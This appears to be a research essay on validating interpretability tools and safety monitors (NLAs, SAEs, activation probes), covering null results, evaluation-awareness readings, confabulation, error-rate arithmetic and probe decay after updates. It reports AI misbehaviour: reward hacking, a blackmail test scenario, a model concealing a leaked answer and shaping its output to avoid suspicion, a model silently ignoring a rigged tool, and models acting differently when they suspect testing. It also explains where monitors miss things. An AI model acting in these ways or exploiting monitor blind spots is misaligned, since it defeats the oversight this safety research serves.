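To test a tool, the researchers gave a predictor agent the conversation and one claim, and asked how probable the claim was. Some predictors had nothing else to go on. Others could query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times, and each NLA or SAE query could cover 32 tokens. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one:

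| Predictor's evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers then varied the number of queries and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't help.

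The interpretability tools' output did influence the predictors. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about listing famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the predictor with the NLA inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity. Gemma had actually copied a default value from the description of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. A predictor without the NLA found "xqc" only in that tool description and favoured the right answer.

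In other cases, the NLA showed that Gemma had memorised an association, and this corrected the predictor. Overall, though, it made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for a net loss of about two points across all claims.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only three of 479 true claims had a description that explicitly stated that one caused the other. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

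### What the null result leaves open

The predictors had read-only access, which excluded steering and ablation. This limit was necessary because a predictor that can change the prompt or the activations can run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result therefore provides no evidence about tools that work by intervening on the model. The best possible performance is also unclear, because some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit.

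The task is also only a proxy for the questions developers want to answer. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters, so nobody needs an NLA for that. Interpretability tools are more valuable for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a decision. The researchers argue that failing on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for the harder ones. This is reasonable when the two kinds of question are similar, but in CHIVE the cause is usually in the prompt, where a good reader can find it. A hidden objective appears nowhere in the prompt, so an NLA that mentions reward models during a conversation about recipes gives the investigator new information. Such content, unrelated to the conversation, helped in the games with planted behaviours.

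A tool may also fail because the activations contain little of the information it is meant to find. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from an NLA's description of the square whether the square had misled the model. The judge's accuracy rose during the first 100 steps of the NLA's training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the NLA's design raised it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and that this could also explain the CHIVE result.

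The other possibility is that the activations contain the information but current tools don't extract it, in which case better tools might. If the activations don't contain it, researchers will have to study weights or circuits instead. Either way, when Alder's developer can test a suspected cause by editing the prompt, a reading from one of these tools is a poor substitute for that test.

### Manipulating a belief that nobody can observe

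A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with customers. Developers can search its written reasoning for such suspicions, but the model may not write them down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unwritten suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6. They could not check the NLA's readings directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes.

For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and a language model graded the descriptions. If at least one description referred to a test or benchmark, the model counted as aware in that transcript. Mentioning only an exam-like format did not count. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them. This is good evidence that the grader classifies the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions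 are true.

Anthropic then compared tests with real use. In internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding assistant, the method flagged 2 of 50, or 4%. Anthropic took this as a rough noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion. The rates were 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of destructive actions such as deleting files, against less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. These large differences are more convincing than the count of evaluations above 5%, because the noise level comes from only 50 transcripts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% may not differ from real use.

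The researchers also steered the model by adding or subtracting a "this is a test" vector at every layer while it worked through six evaluations. As expected, adding the vector raised the measured awareness on all six, and subtracting it lowered the measured awareness. But because they steered every layer, including the one the NLA reads, an NLA that merely detected the vector would have passed this test.

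Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that none of the manipulations shows that this state is a belief, because a state that encoded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether the prompt is formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. The steering results are evidence against formatting as the whole explanation, since the prompts stayed the same. However, the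 two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the readings may sometimes reflect testing as a topic of conversation.

Alder's developer could separate some of these explanations by collecting the missing combinations, as with the deception probe that detected money. Some real customers send stiff, templated requests that look like exam questions. The developer could also copy natural-looking customer sessions and add one subtle clue that gives the test away, such as an impossible date. If the readings are high for the templated requests and don't rise when the clue is added, they probably reflect how the session looks. If they rise only when the clue is there, belief becomes a more plausible explanation. Better behaviour from Alder in the sessions with high readings would further support that explanation.

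### Direction without calibration

Even if the readings do track a belief, these experiments show only that they move in the right direction. The percentages themselves depend on how many tokens the researchers read. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a response would produce a description that mentions a test. Then, if the tokens are independent,

probability that at least one of 50 does = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

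With 100 tokens the rate would be 63%, even though the model had not changed. A rate of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model recognised 26% of the problems as tests or was 26% confident. Anthropic's announcement describes the figure as awareness on 26% of problems, which is more than the experiments support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the numbers only to compare evaluations or conditions.

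One evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA detected less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing. This is partly due to sampling, since 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short passage. But even on tokens right next to the passage, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A low reading from the NLA is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test.

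Bazzani and Mossing built a test closer to Alder's fault. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as looking up a record, but broke the tool the model needed. They kept the conversations in which the model made up a result and didn't admit it. A judge checked whether the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model knew, for example by mentioning "mock license records". The researchers know that the record is false because they broke the tool, but they still have to infer whether the model represented it as false. Scores also varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA. A developer who wanted to use it on Alder should run the same tasks with a working tool, to see how often the descriptions wrongly suggest that a genuine record is fake.

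### How often NLA descriptions are wrong

An NLA's claims about the text the model was reading are easy to check, unlike its claims about beliefs, which nobody can check one by one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA for Opus 4.6 made many false claims about the text. Claims about themes, such as that a passage is about Korean history, were right more often than claims about details like quotations. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

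*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the rates for four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge split each description into claims and checked them against the text. Another saw only the description and tried to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model the NLA reads | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | True continuation identified |
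| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can therefore identify the passage almost perfectly even when most of its claims are unsupported. Some unsupported claims may not be mistakes, since an NLA might correctly report that the model is predicting a word that hasn't appeared yet. But many are invented. One description of a passage about the performer Jonn Hart's real name gave three different names, all wrong.

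Names, numbers and quotations seem to be the least reliable parts of an NLA's output. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, reports that the text didn't support about 90% of them. The reconstructor also relied on them most. The fraction of variance explained fell by 0.219 when they were replaced with others of the same kind, and by 0.072 when the topics and styles were rewritten.

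Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. He changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference to the reconstruction. He warns that this is a lower bound because the method misses some claims that matter. The two results may also be compatible if details back each other up, as some attention heads do. When five names all suggest Korean history, changing one has little effect on the reconstruction, but changing all five directs the reconstructor to a different subject.

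This supports the advice to read descriptions for their themes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) adds that a description containing false claims can still help a monitor choose between competing accounts, if the claims that distinguish those accounts are true.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly flat rate, and when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing had more success by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 training steps. When they did this throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so an NLA could learn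 to describe the text accurately and still be wrong about what the model intends.

### Two readings that other methods supported

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found independent support for the NLA's readings of two puzzles from the audit of Opus 4.6.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would switch to and hardly ever named others. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers left in the original language.

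The training data strongly corroborate the hypothesis because the researchers could read them without an interpretability tool, and such a fault in the data would be an odd coincidence if the hypothesis were wrong. The data support the general idea that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language, but not every sentence in the descriptions that led to it.

In the other case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the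 original problem and influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's result.

The NLA's output also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This may well be right, but the agreement about the arithmetic doesn't support it, because evidence for one claim in a description isn't automatically evidence for another.

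It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed. The CHIVE researchers described both puzzles, without their causes, to two Claude models trained before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five hypotheses. For the rigged tool, both models put the right cause first in all ten attempts. For the language switching, one model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, a developer should compare an NLA's leads with guesses from a model that has seen only the behaviour.

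More generally, Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are available for ordinary faults like these, but often not for the hidden objectives and unspoken suspicions that the tool is most needed for. Alder's training data, for example, may contain no document that explains its false reports. But the developer can still derive predictions from the tool's reading. If Alder is writing for an automatic grader, its reports should become more honest when the prompt makes clear that a person will rerun the tests.

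### When agreeing tools share a flaw

A developer who can't find outside evidence may turn to a second interpretability tool. Its agreement adds evidence only if it wouldn't make the same mistake as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tool reports a representation of a grader in 80% of models that have one and in 20% of models that don't. Suppose also that the developer initially sees a 10% chance that Alder has one.

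| Evidence | Probability that Alder represents a grader |
| --- | --- |
| One tool reports it | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% |
| Two tools report it, with independent errors | 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.036) = 64% |
| Two tools report it, but always give the same answer | 31% |

Most pairs of tools probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. Activation oracles and NLAs, for example, can both guess from the gist of a text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text could match or beat such tools on one common set of tasks. Tools could therefore do well on those tasks, and agree with each other, using only information in the text.

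SAEs work differently from NLAs, but their labels usually come from a language model too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features agreed strongly with NLA descriptions, even though many of the NLA's specific claims were false. The SAE features were mostly broader than those claims, so the two could agree on the subject of a passage when the NLA's details were wrong.

The NLA's own reconstructor is an even weaker independent check, because it learned to read that particular verbalizer's descriptions. An NLA that began with false descriptions rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one. In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the two modules developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor depended on that wording far less often, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues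 saw little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly. Testing with a separate reconstructor is still a sensible precaution, but it can't catch a mistake that both reconstructors learned from the same kind of data.

Alder's developer can measure how often two tools make the same error by running both on assistants known to report their tests honestly. In the example above, if each tool wrongly reports a grader in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both should make that error in about 4% of cases. If both make it in nearly 20%, the second tool adds almost no evidence. The developer should also show the same transcripts to a language model without access to the activations. If the model suggests a grader as often as the tools do, the tools may agree only because the transcripts make a grader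 easy to guess.

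## Error rates and what a clean result shows

After retraining, Alder has stopped giving false test reports, and none of the reviewers' tools finds a fault in it. How much this should reassure them depends on three numbers. The miss rate is the share of faulty cases that a tool passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty. For a single model, the base rate becomes a prior, which is the probability the reviewers would have given to a fault before they ran the tool.

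### Updating on an alarm or a clean result

Bayes' rule combines the three. If p is the prior, d the detection rate (1 minus the miss rate) and a the false-alarm rate, then

probability of a fault after an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

probability of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior is 2%, and that the tool detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 10,000 models like Alder, 200 would have the fault:

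| | Tool flags | Tool passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty models | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound models | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 180/670, or 27%. Nearly three quarters of the alarms are false, even though the tool is fairly accurate, because sound models far outnumber faulty ones. A clean result lowers the probability to 20/9,330, or about 0.2%.

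Now suppose the 90% came from planted faults, and the tool detects only 30% of faults that arise naturally. It would pass 140 of the 200 faulty models, so a clean result would lower the probability of a fault only from 2% to 140/9,450, or about 1.5%. Reviewers would see the same readout from a tool that detected 90% of natural faults.

A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − d)/(1 − a) whatever the prior, so reviewers who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strong the evidence is. This factor is 0.11 for the better tool and 0.74 for the worse one. A reviewer who starts with a 20% probability of a fault would end at 2.6% with the first and 16% with the second.

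The formula also shows which error rate to reduce. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the probability after an alarm from 27% to 65%, but would barely change the value of a clean result, which depends almost entirely on the miss rate.

### How little a small test set proves

The developer has to estimate the miss rate from a limited number of faulty models. Suppose the tool catches the fault in all n of them. If its true miss rate is m and the models are independent, the probability of such a perfect record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

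m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 56 models, the bound is 5.2%. One miss would raise it to about 8%. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need to test 299 faulty models without a miss.

These figures assume that each model is a separate test. But AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, in four versions each. If a tool that finds a behaviour in one version always finds it in the other three, 56 successes count as only 14, and the bound rises to 19%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, because the way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can find it. A developer who doesn't know how closely the versions are related should report the higher bound.

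Shire and Kim (2026) face a similar problem in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, their study of what happens to a probe when its model changes. Some of their intervals come from resampling seven to nine pairs of models. They warn that these intervals may not achieve 95% coverage, because some pairs share a model.

The same formula applies to false-alarm rates, which researchers often estimate from even fewer models. An audit that flags neither of two benign models, as in Anthropic's game with the saboteurs, could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

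The 5% and 19% bounds apply to Alder only if Alder resembles the test models. The calculation treats the test models as random draws from some population and bounds the miss rate only for that population. If the test models all learned their faults from narrow training, a perfect record on them doesn't show how often the tool misses faults that arise in ordinary training.

This uncertainty can matter far more than the size of the test set. Suppose the reviewers see an even chance that the tool works as well on Alder as on the test models, with a miss rate of 5%, and think that otherwise it would miss 70% of faults. The miss rate they should expect is

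0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 70% = 37.5%

and a clean result would take their 2% only to 0.8%. Ten thousand more test models of the same kind could reduce the 37.5% to 35% at best. A few faults of a different kind would probably be more useful.

### Choosing a threshold

A deployed probe scores individual sessions, so its developer can measure error rates on thousands of cases. But someone must choose a threshold before those rates can be calculated. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

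Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted average of several error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. Real attacks are rare, so they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic, but were willing to flag an occasional student asking about a famous data breach. Earlier in the project, they had given misses a weight of only 1. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the two weightings gave these results:

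| Weight on misses | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks over several turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |

They changed the weight because the first row had too many misses. The weights also affect which of 100 training runs they keep, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the false-alarm rate from one row and the miss rate from the other belong to different monitors, so quoting them together misrepresents both.

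### Longer and unfamiliar inputs

Error rates also depend on what people send. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and deliberately tested them on other kinds. Their long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of code, with a short request placed at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. The table compares a linear probe with the selected probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they asked to classify the text:

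| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages over all positions, so a short attack in a long prompt hardly changes its score. A developer who had tested it only on short prompts would have expected it to miss about one attack in seven, but it missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts. Its false-alarm rate on long prompts was low, so a dashboard that showed only alarms would not have revealed the problem.

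The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. This fixes the dilution but raises the risk of false alarms on long prompts, which have more places where a score can exceed the threshold by chance. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger one 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger one 59% of the time. The selected probe largely avoided this problem, but another probe, which relies on the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones.

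Some of the test sets were small. The reported false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so there were apparently 61 such conversations. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then mean seven false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22%.

### False alarms at high volume

Suppose a service has a million sessions a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. At the selected probe's error rates for short prompts, it would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless sessions, so only 1.3% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

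Kramár and colleagues deal with this by combining the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases at both ends of its scale, and the language model handles those in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. The developer has to test the combination as a whole. Multiplying the two false-alarm rates would give too low an estimate, since the probe and the language model may flag the same harmless questions as attacks.

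A tool that monitors many sessions also needs a large test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 harmless sessions causes an alarm, a developer needs to test about 30,000 harmless sessions and get no alarms. The Gemini researchers had 33,132 ordinary short prompts in their test set, but only 812 long ones.

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem in software that alerts engineers when a system's input data change. Even detectors with an acceptable false-alarm rate produce frequent false alarms when they run continuously, and engineers begin to ignore them or switch them off. A daily check with a false-alarm rate of 5% has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. Once nobody reads the alerts, the whole system has a miss rate of 100%, however accurate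 the detector is.

### Monitoring for reward hacking

Alder's false reports were a case of reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting it. The researchers studied three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

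They found the signal, a direction in activation space, by comparing average activations on simple invented code examples. To check what the direction represents, they looked for internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at a task by hiding information in an image. This is good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a metric, but the probe may detect the topic rather than the act, like the deception probe that detected money. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and they generalize well beyond their training data.

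The high base rate affects how to interpret any monitor's results on these benchmarks. Take the invented tool from before, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms:

| Base rate | Probability of a fault after an alarm | After a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 96% | 99.8% | 72% |

If 96% of the runs in a benchmark contain reward hacking, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. The share of correct alarms on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy on a service where reward hacking is rare. A customer would need the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, measured on their own traffic.

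Both the base rate and the error rates depend on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. A developer who cared only about false reports would find fewer cases in the same runs, and would count some of the probes' correct alarms as false.

Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it also has a commercial interest in the result. The page that presents the research links to pricing and product demonstrations. This interest is a good reason for another group to measure the error rates on runs the company didn't choose, though it isn't evidence against the findings.

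### Why labels for deception are hard to obtain

Measuring a tool's error rates requires knowing which cases are faulty. Security experts can label a request for a cyberattack by reading it, but to label a statement as deceptive, they would have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, where a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They give three reasons why a false statement may not qualify as strategic deception.

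A model's misleading answers could be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without thinking about their beliefs, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell which kind of behaviour it is, researchers have to change what the listener seems to know and see whether the model behaves differently.

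The model could also be playing a role. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is an agent guarding secret documents, and the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a thriller and described its own rigid posture. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would label the answer to the president dishonest, although Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone.

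Finally, the prompt might change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this identity. They think its belief about itself had probably changed, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity.

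Wrong labels can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a test set contains 95 role-played lies and 5 strategic ones, all labelled "deceptive". A probe that catches every role-played lie and no strategic lie would have a measured detection rate of 95%. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers (AUROC 1.000) in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The lies came from role-play and from a game in which the model had to bluff. The result is strong evidence that the languages share a signal, but it can't show whether that signal is also present when a model lies unprompted.

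Different kinds of lies may also need separate error rates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* built probes for 16 types of deception, and only half of them ranked in the top three at detecting the type they were built for.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem and find all of them useful but insufficient. If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But a test set built from such cases contains only lies that the model admits to, so a probe could score well by detecting the admission. Researchers could instead target any statement the model knows to be false, or train a false belief into it, but in both cases they still have to establish what it believes. Deception in ordinary use would be the most relevant, but it is at least as hard to label, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all. Detectors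 trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without confirmed examples of strategic lies, so the upper bound on the miss rate remains 100%.

Alder's developer could more easily validate the probe on whether Alder's reports are true. The logs record whether the tests ran, so anyone can label a report as true or false without knowing what Alder believed. The developer should call a probe validated on those labels a detector of false reports. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that detecting concrete behaviour in current models may be more tractable than detecting strategic deception.

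### When validation expires

Error rates are measured for a particular combination of probe, threshold, model and traffic, and they may no longer hold if any of these changes.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning.

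A probe can also fail while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a later public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was for a probe on a Mistral model, and that probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.006. With a million harmless sessions a day, that rise would produce about 150,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000. After a different Mistral update, the detection rate fell from 74% to 37% while the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

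AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. If it subtracts 2, the probe misses more attacks.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of updates, most of which replaced a basic text-predicting model with its chat version. That is a bigger change than most developers would make to a model with a live monitor. But the two groups also differed in their data and prompt format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in large increases to the kind of update.

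The developer can correct the false-alarm rate with little work by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine cases where Shire and Kim reported it. The new threshold doesn't restore detection, however. One Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% afterwards with the new threshold. Measuring that loss requires labelled harmful prompts, which are usually harder to collect than harmless ones.

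When a tool's validation expires, the developer has to check the tool again, and it may well pass. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on an early version of a coding model. Further training made reward hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor still detected it.

Changing the threshold also makes the old error rates obsolete, even if the model stays the same. Suppose Alder's operators raise the threshold because they can't keep up with the alarms. They can recalculate both error rates from the scores saved during validation. But if they try many thresholds and keep the one that looks best on those scores, they need fresh examples to get unbiased estimates of those rates.

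Training on the tool's own output is a more serious problem. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that when developers penalise a model for whatever a monitor flags, the monitor may stop detecting reward hacking later in training. They discuss monitors that read text, but the same concern applies to a probe. After such training, fewer alarms could mean that the model misbehaves less or that the tool detects less of its misbehaviour.

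This can happen even if the model never learns to avoid the monitor. Suppose Alder gives 1,000 false reports a week and the probe flags 900 of them. If training on the flags eliminates those 900, the 100 that remain are the ones the probe misses. Its miss rate has gone from 10% to 100%, although neither the probe nor the threshold has changed, and the dashboard shows no false reports. To find the remaining 100, the developer needs a check that wasn't used in training, such as comparing a random sample of Alder's reports with the test logs.

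## The evidence a release decision should require

Nobody knows how often interpretability tools miss some of the faults that worry reviewers most, such as strategic deception. Developers use the tools before releases anyway. Whether that is a problem depends on how much the release decision relies on the tools' results. The best public evidence of this reliance comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it.

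### What the tools contributed to Anthropic's reviews

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to identify possible causes of two faults already visible in the model's outputs. The model had replied in Russian and had disregarded a rigged tool. The researchers checked both causes by other means.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason, since it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction, and none of the stated reasons was an interpretability finding.

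Interpretability played a larger part in assessing the model's behavior. In one internal session, an early version was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It accidentally found the answer through an overly broad search, submitted it without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so the result wouldn't look suspicious. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features associated with cheating became active when the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the interval. The descriptions from the NLA's verbalizer were consistent with the SAE results.

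These readings mostly corroborated what the model had written, since it had stated in its visible reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". They were more informative about whether the leak was an accident. No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was accidental. This is a small-scale negative result, and its strength as evidence depends on how often the features would stay inactive during a deliberate search.

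Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor training. Its pipeline flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those with an innocent explanation, such as a model reading a text about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Rewarding that solution could have taught the model to ignore restrictions it represented as legitimate.

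The label can be wrong and still serve this purpose, because it brought the transcript to someone who could confirm that the tool was missing. But a cut-off at the top 1% only fixes how many calibration transcripts the pipeline flags, so it doesn't show how many troubling transcripts fall below it.

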